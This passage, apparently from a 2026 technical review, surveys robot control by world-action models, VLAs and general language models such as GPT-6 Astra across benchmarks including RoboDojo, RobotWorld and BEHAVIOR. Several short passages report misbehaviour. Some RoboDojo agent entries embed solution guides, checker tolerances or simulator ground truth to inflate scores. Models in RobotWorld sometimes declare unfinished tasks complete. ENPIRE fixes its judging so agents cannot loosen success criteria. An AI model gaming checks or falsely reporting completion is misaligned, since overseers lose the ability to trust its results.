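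Other models share some of the advantages claimed for WAMs. Helix 2.5 improved greatly with human video, and so did GR00T N1.7, which Nvidia trained on more than 20,000 hours of it. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a VLA small enough to run on the robot, can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. DreamZero needed half an hour of data, but it moved between two similar robots.

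An experiment cited in Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* as clear evidence for the WAM architecture mainly shows the value of earlier training on actions from many domains. It compared two policies that had the same robot data, training method and computing power but started from different versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 model. The policy whose starting version had already trained on those actions had a success rate of 36.8% on the simulated benchmark RoboLab, compared with 28.1% for the other. The experiment did not compare a WAM with a VLA.

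A fair comparison would give both systems the same amount of earlier video and robot training, the same final demonstrations, and the same time to choose an action. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* acknowledges that such clean comparisons are still missing and predicts that a hybrid will win. π0.7 is already close to a hybrid because it is a VLA that can follow images from a separate world model.

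## GPT-6 Astra: a general-purpose model controlling robot arms

Every system described so far learned about movement from recordings of robots or people. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a general-purpose language model that can also process images. In the experiments below, researchers connected it to robot arms without training it further.

Two months earlier, this approach hardly worked. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several language models tried to complete 40 household tasks from LIBERO by controlling a simulated arm. Claude Mythos Preview, made by the researchers' own company, Anthropic, did best, succeeding 5.5% of the time. Several other models never succeeded.

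### RoboDojo

Astra's main test used a benchmark from July 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, wanted to separate abilities that a single success rate mixes together. They built 18 tasks for real robots and 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms. The simulated tasks make five kinds of demand:

- Generalisation tasks change the lighting, background and objects, and scatter up to 25 distracting items over the table.
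- Memory tasks depend on something the cameras no longer show. In one, the robot watches another arm put objects into a basket and then has to repeat the order.
- Precision tasks include inserting a key and plugging in a charger.
- Long-horizon tasks, such as tidying a table, take many steps.
- Open tasks give the goal in words or pictures, and the robot has to work out which objects are meant.

### One target at a time

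Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, allowed no learned policy between the language model and the arms. Each decision goes through four steps:

1. The model receives the instruction, an image from each of three cameras, the positions of both grippers and a written record of the trial so far.
2. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, and a note on what it sees and why it is making the move.
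3. Conventional software checks the target, calculates the joint angles and plans a path. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The arm moves. The model then receives new images and a report of how far the gripper ended up from its target.

A target has up to seven numbers per arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper's opening. To lift a cup straight up, the model only has to change the height. It can make up to 100 decisions in a trial. Only movement counts toward the simulator's step limit, so the model isn't penalized for answering slowly. To save space, the software drops all images except those from the last two turns, but it keeps the model's notes.

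This is a closed loop, but it is much slower than a VLA's because Astra picks a destination and does not look again until the arm has stopped.

The researchers also gave the model RoboDojo's description of each task and the stages that earn partial credit, along with general advice, such as using an idle arm's camera to get a better view. The public robot policies had none of this text.

### First place with a 22% success rate

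Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, 50 on each task. It beat all 40 public robot policies on the leaderboard of 10 September, although newer systems had joined by October. The best of the 40, DM0.5, succeeded in 19.34% of trials, and π0.5 in 6.91%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in only 0.88% with the same software, so path planning alone can't explain Astra's result.

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
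|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% |

Astra owes its first place to the open tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would lead by about 24% to 20%. The differences are even larger on individual tasks:

| Task | Astra | Best public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place (push_T) | 60% | 0.7% |
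| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Repeat another arm's sorting order | 36% | 0.7% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles (make_kong) | 0% | 90% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra often seemed to identify the right action in the tasks it failed. In one mahjong trial, it chose the tile that matched its opponent's. In the tube task, it moved the other arm's camera to see past the tube it was holding. While building a tower, it knocked the tower over as it reached for the next block.

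These failures may partly come from the set-up. Astra had no depth measurements, and a tool that accepts one destination at a time is poorly suited to a steady push or a quick catch.

The comparison with the public policies is also imperfect, because nobody reran them with the extra text and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that Astra had seen material about the benchmark in training. However, RoboDojo's version of π0.5 had received extra training on the benchmark's tasks, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a paper by the robot maker Galbot. Galbot also compared the systems on ten tasks from RoboLab, which supplies no training data for them. Most of the tasks involved picking up objects and putting them somewhere. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, π0.5 in 18 and DreamZero in 17.

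A separate group using its own control software got a similar result on RoboDojo. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 26.92% success rate for Astra.

### An example did not help

Language models often do better after seeing an example, so Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful run of the same task with the objects in different places. They presented the run either as images with gripper positions or as a written description. They ran 340 trials with each format and compared them with trials on the same layouts without an example.

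Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with image demonstrations and to 12.9% with text demonstrations. The images turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures, a difference that could be due to chance. The text turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures, which is much harder to explain by chance. Astra may have copied positions that suited the other layout, but the experiment can't confirm this. However, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could learn simple movements from demonstrations.

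### Noticing and correcting mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether Astra could adapt during a trial. They took eight layouts in which it had picked up the right object and interfered with its cameras or movements without explaining the change. Astra succeeded in six of the eight when they mirrored every image, and in three when they shifted each movement by an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction.

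Astra succeeded in four trials when the researchers reversed the direction of every axis. In one of them, it saw the near edge of the table where it had expected a pair of scissors, and noted that its "forward/back estimate was reversed". It picked up the scissors after several more corrections. The limits listed in the tool's description had also changed, which may have helped Astra notice the reversal.

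In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such corrections are. They collected Astra's trials from 12 benchmarks, along with the model's note on what each movement was meant to achieve. Astra then acted as a critic and judged from the images whether each movement had achieved its aim.

Astra made at least one failed movement in 49.8% of its successful trials. It recovered from 38.9% of failures within ten actions and from 57.7% by the end of the trial. It completed 75.1% of the trials that had no failed movements and 40.3% of those that had one or two. These results are much stronger evidence of recovery than Figure's videos of Helix 2.5, because they also include the failures that Astra didn't correct.

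Du and colleagues also report that Astra's choice of object, category or order caused only 0.2% of failed movements. However, they counted a choice as wrong only when the movement contradicted Astra's note. If Astra misread the instruction, decided to take the wrong cup and took it, the movement would count as a success.

A test from November avoids this problem. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed the same starting scene several times, asking for a different object each time. A GPT-6 agent went for the right object every time in 44 of 50 scenes. Ten trained policies did so in 39 of 1,000 (3.9%), below the 16% expected from choosing at random. In 68% of scenes, the policies moved the same object whatever the instruction. In the block tasks they had trained on, they never needed the instruction to tell one object from another.

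### Real arms

When Zhang and colleagues tried Astra on real robots, it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, which can't happen in simulation, and the researchers stopped the tests. Nobody was hurt. They kept 33 trials, only one of which was a complete success, but this sample is too selective to estimate a success rate.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (October 2026), Leet, Menon and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a real two-armed robot, in 15 configurations that differed in reasoning effort or speed of service. The six tasks, taken from RoboDojo, were stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. Each configuration had 20 trials per task, with at most 40 actions per trial and a limit on how far an arm could move in one action.

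The strongest models averaged progress scores of 45% to 48%. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Complete success was fairly rare except in bowl stacking, where the five stronger models succeeded in at least 70% of trials and the other four models in at most 25%.

GPT-6 Astra graded all 1,800 trials from video, including its own. It gave credit for the furthest stage reached, even if the model being graded later undid that progress. Du and colleagues found that Astra's judgements of single movements were close to people's, which is some support for using it as a grader. But when the vision model that Wang and colleagues tested made errors, it always mistook failures for successes. If Astra tends to err the same way, every score here is somewhat too high.

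### Lifting a bowl to find out

The bowls were wider than the gripper could open, so the robot had to pinch one by its side. The side was so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held the bowl or had closed on nothing. Weaker models often misinterpreted the reading and wasted actions grasping bowls they already held. Stronger models consistently lifted the bowl a little to check.

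The belief formula shows why lifting works as a test of the grasp. Suppose the robot's belief that it holds the bowl is 60%. If the gripper reading is equally likely whether or not the robot holds the bowl, the reading cancels out of the formula and the belief stays at 60%. But suppose the cameras show the bowl rising in 95% of lifts after a good grasp and 2% after a failed one. If they show it rising this time, the belief increases to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.008), or about 99%.

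Lifting is therefore a good example of noticing a result, because the model acts to find out what its last action did. Lifting for this purpose also seems to require some expectation of what a successful grasp would look like. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated trials, Astra similarly raised the scissors a few millimetres to check its grip.

### How fast the scores rose

To measure progress, Leet and colleagues took the configurations that had set a new record when they came out. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the score S against the release date t:

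ln S = a + bt

The score then doubles every (ln 2) / b days. For models released from July to October 2026, the doubling time was 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days.

The interval is lopsided because of Argon's tiny lead. When the researchers resampled the trials, Argon set a record in 45% of the samples, and the estimated doubling time in those samples was around 53 days. In the rest, the estimates centred on 42 days. The interval accounts for chance variation in the trials, but not for the choice of six tasks. The trend can't last long on this scale, since one more doubling would take the score from 48% to 96%.

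Speed and cost also improved between July and September. The highest speed rose from 12.4 to 54.4 completed stages of a task per hour, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 to $0.38 per completed stage. But no model is both fast and cheap: Astra's fastest service cost $4.51 per stage, while the cheapest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took more than four minutes per stage. Argon completed only about seven stages an hour, and its long pauses occasionally left an arm outstretched until the arm overheated.

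All these models are slow compared with robot policies. According to *LEASH* (2026), Nvidia's report *Astranomy* found that Astra succeeded far more often than π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks but took about 285 times as long to respond to each call.

### More time, and permission to write code

Many of Leet and colleagues' trials ended because the model had used up its 40 actions. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra up to two hours on the same type of arm, provided depth measurements, and let it write and run programs, for example to calculate an object's position from an image.

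Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations. After watching a video, it assembled eight parts into four pairs in 8 of 10 trials. It turned six dice to a requested number in all 10 trials and hit a target with a thrown object in 9 of 10. The exception was folding both ends of a towel at once, which worked in 3 of 5 trials. The samples are small, so even 8 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate between about 49% and 94%.

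The successful assembly trials took 37 minutes and cost $16.62 on average. Folding a towel one end at a time took 51 minutes and cost $24.14. In one 49-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and the robot's actions took 24%.

A faster version grouped routine movements together and returned control to the model if something unexpected happened. It cut the assembly time to 7.6 minutes and the cost to $3.82, and succeeded in 24 of 25 trials across five configurations. Smaller models may reduce the cost further. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, an open model that can run on local computers, on 5,658 of Astra's successful simulated runs. Qwen3.6's success rate on one simulated benchmark rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra.

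Jia and colleagues also compared Astra with ASPIRE, a method in which a language model writes the robot's program beforehand. Astra wrote these programs too, and refined each one in simulation and on the real robot before the researchers froze it for testing. The frozen program built a pyramid of blocks in all 25 simulated trials but only 1 of 10 real ones. When Astra made decisions during the task, it built the pyramid in all 10 real trials. Because the same model wrote the program and controlled the robot, much of the difference probably comes from Astra's ability to see what happened and change the plan.

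### When code works better

Programs are most useful when a robot has to react faster than a language model can. Berman and colleagues estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models they tested produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they paused the simulation while each model decided. Even so, all the models struggled to control a robot dog directly. Several wrote programs that could keep it balanced for nearly two seconds, but none could make a collapsed humanoid stand up.

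In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Astra wrote a program that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new joint positions 20 times a second. Astra improved the program by observing its results, and after 33 attempts the program scored 0.90 out of 1 on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", on a measure that penalises wrong and missed notes. The same program scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had never played but 0.56 on a D major scale, so some of what Astra learned applied only to certain keys.

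Berman and colleagues found that newer models' advantage came mostly from this kind of repeated attempt. Most generations of Claude did about equally well on their first attempts at simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, but later generations improved much more after a failure.

The tools also affect which models look capable. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the weaker models in Leet and colleagues' trials, but with Jia and colleagues' tools, each completed a two-pair assembly in all five trials. In Anthropic's tests, a cursor that reported the distance to a chosen point in the image raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten LIBERO tasks from 6% to 32%. Some failures at direct control therefore come from errors in locating things precisely rather than in choosing what to do.

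### Foreseeing a mistake

Astra is better at recognizing the results of its actions than at predicting them. When one of the stronger models scored badly in Leet and colleagues' trials, it had usually made a mistake it could not undo, so checking the result afterwards did not help. Models knocked objects off the table, bumped the safe shut before filling it, or squeezed the curved lid of a pen so that it shot out of reach.

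Zhou and colleagues designed a set of simulated tasks, LIBERO-GeoMotion, to test this weakness. The instructions are easy to understand, but the robot has to combine precise turns and movements and anticipate what it will touch. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of trials. The researchers attribute the low success rate partly to Astra's failure to anticipate consequences, although imprecise control could also cause many of the failures. On real robots, Astra reliably picked up and placed objects but succeeded in only 40% of trials overall, and some of its grasps were unsafe.

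These experiments don't show whether Astra chooses movements based on the results it expects. Astra gives reasons for each movement in its notes, but a model can write a sensible reason that didn't influence its choice. Researchers could test this by asking Astra to predict the results of several possible movements, simulating each one from the same starting point, and checking whether Astra picks the ones it predicts will work.

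### Newer models

ManipScope also includes an early result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Li and colleagues tested each language model in 240 trials across 48 simulated scenes and compared the models with robot policies trained on related tasks but not on those scenes.

| | Success rate | Average time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.4% | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 75.7% | 5 minutes |
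| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.8% | 14 minutes |
| G0.5, the best trained policy | 42.3% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29.5% | 47 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.4% | 33 minutes |

The two versions of Astra succeeded about equally often, but the new one took less than half the time, partly because it needed 16 calls per trial instead of 25. The comparison isn't exact, because the older version received differently worded instructions in about a third of its trials. Argon's success rate here was less than half of Opus 5.5's, although Argon had narrowly beaten it on Leet and colleagues' real arms.

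## Reasoning models combined with learned motor skills

Working alone, GPT-6 Astra usually chose the right object but could rarely build a tower or insert a tube. The trained policies on RoboDojo had nearly the opposite strengths. In the combined design, a reasoning model chooses the next skill and a VLA, WAM or program carries it out. A check then determines whether to continue, retry or replan.

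The idea is older than today's models. In 2022, SayCan chose among ready-made skills, and in Code as Policies a language model wrote programs that called perception and control functions. π0.5 and Helix 02 build a similar division between reasoning and motor control into a single system.

### A cup, a slip and a recovery

Suppose again that a robot has to put a cup in a closed cabinet. The reasoning model receives the instruction, camera images and a list of skills. It selects "open the cabinet door" and passes those words to a VLA, which moves the arm. A vision model then compares new images with the expected result. If the door is open, the reasoning model sends the instruction "pick up the cup", and the robot lifts the cup briefly to confirm the grasp.

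Halfway to the cabinet, the cup slips. The survey by Hu and colleagues gives a rule for when the reasoning model should step in. If its last decision came at time τₖ, its next one comes at

τₖ₊₁ = min { t > τₖ : βₜ = 1, or eₜ ∈ ℰ, or t − τₖ ≥ Δ }

Here βₜ = 1 means the skill has ended, whether or not it worked. An event at time t is written eₜ, and ℰ is the set of events that interrupt a skill, such as a detected slip. Without that interruption, the arm might carry an empty gripper to the cabinet. Δ is the longest the robot may go without a new decision.

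Before the robot can try the grasp again, the reasoning model has it open its gripper, back away and find the cup, which may be lying on its side. The model also has to guess why the cup slipped, since weak force, a bad grip and a control error can all look the same. If a firmer grip works, the robot carries on to the cabinet, where a separate check determines whether the cup is standing on the shelf. If the cup has rolled out of reach, the robot should ask for help or stop.

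Galbot recorded a simulated example in which Astra supervised π0.5 as two robot hands stacked disks on a peg. When π0.5 proposed releasing a disk, Astra detected that the disk was still above its support. Astra lowered it in small steps until it touched, then let π0.5 release it. In another trial, Astra's corrections did harm by moving a disk away from the peg, and π0.5 brought it back. The pair completed 5 of 10 trials.

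### What a planner adds to a VLA

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) compared a VLA working alone with two layered versions called Hi-VLA. All three used the same VLA on each task. The tests used ALOHA, a two-armed robot at a table, and each simulation result is based on 1,000 trials.

| | VLA alone | Simple layered version | Best layered version |
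|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long tasks | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Real robot, fruits on the right plate | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The planner helped most on long tasks, as expected, since each extra step is another chance to fail. But the planner alone does not explain the full rise from 25% to 67%. The best simulated version also had a better check, a reasoning mode, lessons from earlier trials and contact data that only a simulator can supply. The simple version had none of these and returned control to the planner at fixed intervals, so its 41% is a safer estimate of what a planner alone can do. The real robot worked without simulator data and recovered from a misplaced fruit, but 15 fruits in five trials is a small sample.

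The choice of VLA mattered more than the size of the planner. A small planner did about as well as a large one if it could reason before answering, but a larger VLA followed instructions better and improved the whole system. A planner can't correct a mistake if the policy below it ignores the new instruction. Narrow training was harmful, as π0.5 trained further on a single instruction had a 32% success rate on a separate set of LIBERO tasks, compared with 73% for the ordinary π0.5.

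They also compared ways to decide when a skill should end. Checking for success worked best, even when the check made a moderate number of errors. Asking the planner to predict how long the skill would take worked worst, probably because the VLA's speed varied too much.

Results from other studies differ on how much monitoring helps. Hu and colleagues describe CheckVLA, which predicts what the cameras should show after an action, compares this with what they do show, and revises the rest of the movement if necessary. It succeeded in 36.1% of simulated kitchen trials, compared with 27.6% for replanning at regular intervals under the same limit on model calls. In the RoboCerebra study, adding monitoring and memory to a planner changed the results by less than two percentage points in every condition, and sometimes made them worse.

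### Astra with π0.5

Hi-VLA adds a planner to a learned policy. Galbot instead asked whether adding a learned policy helps a reasoning model that can already control the arms. In the combined version, the learned policy, π0.5, proposed 50 movement steps at a time. The reasoning model, Astra, either carried out the first 1 to 15 of them or replaced them with a short correction.

On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials (26%) alone and 24 of 50 (48%) with π0.5, which supplied 86% of the movement in the combined runs. Adding π0.5 raised progress scores from 12 to 64 for building a tower and from 40 to 100 for folding clothes, but lowered the score for sorting objects from a perfect 100 to 71. The combination also used 45% fewer tokens than Astra alone. The comparison somewhat favours the combined design, because this version of π0.5 had trained on the benchmark's tasks and Galbot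 chose mostly tasks on which it had room to improve.

RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, provided a test on tasks that π0.5 had not trained on. Here Astra could also rewrite π0.5's instructions.

| RoboCasa tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills seen in π0.5's training | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Combinations seen in its training | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
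| New combinations | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| All | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |

On new combinations, adding π0.5 reduced Astra's success rate from 56% to 36%. π0.5 alone almost never completed these tasks, so most of its proposals were probably poor, and Astra had to recognise and replace them. Overall, the combined system succeeded on 13 starting scenes where Astra alone failed, and the reverse happened on nine. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 52% of the time (p = 0.5235), so the experiment doesn't establish which system is better overall. The two versions also managed their records of the trial differently.

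Adding Astra can make π0.5 fail at tasks it sometimes completes alone, so a good supervisor has to recognize when not to intervene. π0.5 alone set up a coffee mug in three of five trials and washed lettuce in two of five, but both versions with Astra failed every trial of these tasks.

A reasoning model can hand over to learned motor policies very reliably when the policies suit the job. In one simulated test in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026), an agent that did this failed in only 8 of 500 trials. In one failure, the planned approach knocked over a bottle before any policy had taken control.

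### RoboDojo's ranking in October and December

By 28 October 2026, fifteen systems stood above Astra on RoboDojo, seven weeks after it had beaten every public policy. Eight of the fifteen were VLAs or WAMs working alone, four combined a reasoning model with a learned policy, and three were reasoning models with better tools. The ranking calls a reasoning model that acts through tools or code an "agent". Hu and colleagues reproduce the full list, of which these are a selection:

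| System | Type | Success rate | Precision tasks | Open tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-3 Nano Preview | Agent with WAM | 56.4% | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| PyRUA-Lean | Agent | 50.4% | 38.3% | 58.3% |
| HexaShell-Preview | Agent | 46.9% | 32.0% | 55.3% |
| WorldScape-R² SI | Agent with WAM | 39.4% | 15.5% | 47.5% |
| WALL-OSS-1.0-lite | VLA | 35.0% | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| VPP2 | WAM | 32.3% | 35.2% | 4.0% |
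| GPT-6 Astra | Agent | 22.5% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

GO-3 Nano Preview had the best precision on the list and nearly the best results on open tasks, as one would hope from a combined system. WorldScape-R² SI also pairs an agent with a WAM, but it did worse on precision tasks than PyRUA-Lean, which has no learned policy. Combining the two kinds of model therefore doesn't guarantee strong results on both kinds of task.

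The ranking has since changed again. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) gives the results for 1 December, ranked by success rate excluding the open tasks. The top ten all use an agent. HexaShell leads with 87.5%, while the best VLA reaches 43.4% and the best WAM 40.9%. In October, on the same four groups of tasks, HexaShell's preview version averaged about 45% and GO-3 about 57%.

On the same day, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that a WAM led RoboDojo's main list with 36.05%. Both can be true because RoboDojo lists agents separately. General-purpose models are also gaining elsewhere. They took the first two places in an index of robot benchmarks that Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) published on 23 November, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

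### Same model, different scores

RoboDojo entries differ in much more than their models. VPP2's developers used only the benchmark's standard training data and no agent, according to *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* (高, 2026). Some agents practise on the test tasks beforehand. RoboDojo's team examined the code of top agent entries and found prompts containing solution guides for particular tasks, fixed target coordinates and the success-checking program's tolerances. Other agents read the true positions of objects from the simulator, which a real robot can't do.

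RoboDojo published rules for agents on 14 November. Entries that break them now carry an asterisk and have no rank, according to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026). Even without task-specific help, systems that use the same model can have very different success rates. In *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), software with no task-specific parts raised Astra's success rate from 22.5% to 57.7%.

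In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed the software around Astra in stages to find out where such gains come from. They used no learned policy and measured progress on 111 trials covering all 42 tasks.

| Software around Astra | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 |
| Keeps every image from the trial | 34.7 |
| Also stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds to look again | 38.0 |
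| Also reports the gripper's actual opening and force | 39.8 |
| Also estimates depth from the colour images | 42.4 |
| Also runs code to calculate positions, with no limit on decisions | 50.3 |

Stopping sooner tightens the closed loop, so Astra can interrupt a bad movement before it crosses the table. Estimated depth cut empty grasps from 41 to 16 in 42 trials, even though the distances were wrong by tens of centimetres. The estimates apparently still helped because Astra mainly needed the front-to-back order of objects.

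Much of the weakness in Astra's first results therefore came from the software rather than the model, which makes the case for adding a learned policy less strong. The gap in a comparison such as Galbot's might narrow or reverse if Astra had the better software from the start. However, the improvements are expensive. The average trial cost $3.76 once the software kept every image and $12.53 in the final version. Astra also remains slow. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* reports that 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion on RoboDojo take an average of 55 minutes to compute.

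### Tests beyond the tabletop

RoboDojo covers only two arms at a table. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks that also include walking, driving and flying, and gave each model one attempt at each task. Astra completed 16 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13, a difference too small to rank them. Astra did better at moving objects, but Opus completed three of the four flying tasks, while Astra completed one. Astra failed all 11 walking tasks. Astra cost about $118 per task to run, more than three times as much as Opus.

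Yang and colleagues found that the models could write programs to segment images and calculate a robot's motion, but still failed the task. A gripper would reach the commanded position after losing its object, or the model would correct a fall too late. Sometimes a model declared an unfinished task complete. In these cases, the models were weakest at noticing what their actions had done.

Walking is the clearest example of why learned motor skills still matter. Galbot had Astra generate a humanoid's body movements for a trained controller to follow, which required 1,625 mutually consistent numbers for every half-second of movement. In five successive attempts at an obstacle course, Astra never reached the goal, while a learned motion generator reached it in 13 seconds. Astra did much better when it only had to choose where a robot should go. On one navigation test, it followed route instructions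 to the goal in 46 of 50 trials.

Some models also did much better at planning than at manipulation in Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 test cases from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026). Astra succeeded in 80.3% of planning tasks but 41.8% of manipulation tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon in 70.1% and 44.0%. Opus 5.5 scored about 48% on both. The two sets contain different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard each set is.

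The lowest scores come from RoboWorld, a different benchmark despite the similar name. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used coding agents to build 25 simulations of paid and household work, including welding, laboratory chemistry and folding laundry. Every model tested failed all 25 test tasks, and the average progress score was 0.06 out of 1. The best model succeeded on 32% of an easier subset.

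The developers wanted tasks that current models could not solve, so those zeros don't measure how much ordinary work robots can do. They also checked only that each interaction was physically possible, and didn't require that anyone had completed the whole task. The average score is more informative than the success rate here, and it shows that the models rarely got far.

### Agents that improve robots between trials

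A robot that recovers from a mistake may still repeat it later. Several groups now have agents revise a robot's code, memory or training after each round of trials. An improvement should count as lasting only if it persists after the revisions stop and appears in scenes that were not used to choose the revisions.

The longest published attempt gave a modest result. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), a robot in RoboCasa went through 123 rounds. In each round, software judged every step and grouped the failures, and a coding agent proposed a fix. One task required condiments from a fridge, but they were out of view at the start. The robot reached for similar objects it could see, and the agent kept trying to improve how it ranked those objects. The cause became clear only after people changed the judging software so it could report that the target was not visible.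 The agent then requested a tool for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, these failures had stopped.

However, the loop never solved the whole fridge task. Hu and colleagues add that human repairs and model changes make it hard to attribute the local gains to the agent.

OpenETA uses stricter checks. *ETA* (2026) describes four tests for every proposed change: an automatic check against fixed rules, a review by a model that did not write the change, a repeat of the original task, and a comparison with the old version on tasks reserved for that comparison. No proposal passed all four. Some may still have been useful, because strict tests can reject real improvements. In a separate simulated experiment in *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a strict test with few trials missed 60% of the available improvements. With ten times as many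 trials, the test accepted 229 of 256 updates instead of 81.

ENPIRE works with real robots. People first help set up the procedures for resetting the scene and judging success. Coding agents then watch the trials and revise the policy, the learning algorithm and the training code. The reset and judging procedures stay fixed, so an agent can't raise its score by loosening the criteria for success. *WB-RSI* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) credits ENPIRE with improving real-world manipulation policies. But Hu and colleagues, who reviewed ENPIRE along with the other systems, conclude that the published numbers don't yet establish improvement that carries over between tasks.

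Gains on new layouts of familiar tasks are better supported. SimplEvo, from *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), practises for 15 trials, stops changing its memory and then succeeds in 66.7% of trials on RoboDojo's test layouts. Another system, RAX, averaged 64 points across seven tasks when limited to 16 practice trials per task, and 78 when the limit was 64. More practice doesn't always help. In *ReWeave* (2026), the agent revised its software ten times for folding clothes and for sweeping blocks, but completed neither task in ten test trials.

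A very small amount of practice may not improve overall performance. In *JustRUA*, an agent wrote a library of skills after practising each task once. The library reduced empty grasps from 47 to 33, but the overall score was 37.0 with the library and 38.0 without it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of what a robot should remember. Their simulated humanoid moved boxes and knocked over bottles, and no model's parameters changed during the experiment. With its original memory fixed, the robot completed 22 of 60 tasks. After ten rounds of storing its successes, it completed 38. Storing failures as well raised this to 48, because the robot could avoid repeating a bad contact. The full system, which could also reuse tested skills directly, completed 51.

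In a second test, on 30 new box layouts, the updated system succeeded every time, while one with frozen memory succeeded 28 times. That difference could be due to chance, but the average time per task, counting each failure as 180 seconds, fell from 52 to 12 seconds. During practice, the robot had used a world model to choose between movements. By the tenth round, it completed all 30 tasks without using the world model, because its memory held the movements that had worked.

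## The BEHAVIOR Challenge: household tasks that last for minutes

RoboDojo's tasks need at most about a minute of robot movement, all at one table. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition organised by Stanford researchers, sets whole chores in a simulated house. The robot has to move between rooms, handle many objects and keep track of what it has already done. The 2025 winner completed 12% of its trials. In 2026, with twice as many tasks and less time for each, the winner completed 48%.

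### The tasks and the score

The tasks come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 everyday activities in a simulator that models liquids, cloth and cooking. The robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. The organisers' *call for participation* says a task often requires dozens of skills, and that the robot may have to remember where it left something in another room.

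| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 6.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Houses | 3 | 7 |
| Time limit, relative to the average demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Hidden test scenes per task | 10 | 20 |

The BEHAVIOR Challenge ranks teams by Q-score, which its *Challenge Leaderboard* defines as the share of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end. If a goal can be met in several ways, the score uses the one closest to completion. A system can get a high Q-score without ever completing the task. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that averaged 0.45 on picking up toys but never finished the job in 30 trials.

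The test scenes change where the objects and the robot start, but the tasks, the kinds of objects and usually the order of the steps are the same as in the demonstrations. The challenge therefore doesn't test whether a robot can do a chore it hasn't been shown.

### The 2025 winner

Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, describe the winning entry, which they built on π0.5 for about $13,000. The entry had a Q-score of 0.260 and a success rate of 12.4% on the hidden scenes. Nvidia's Comet, also built on π0.5, came second with 0.251 and 11.4%. Five of the 18 teams never completed a task in the public trials.

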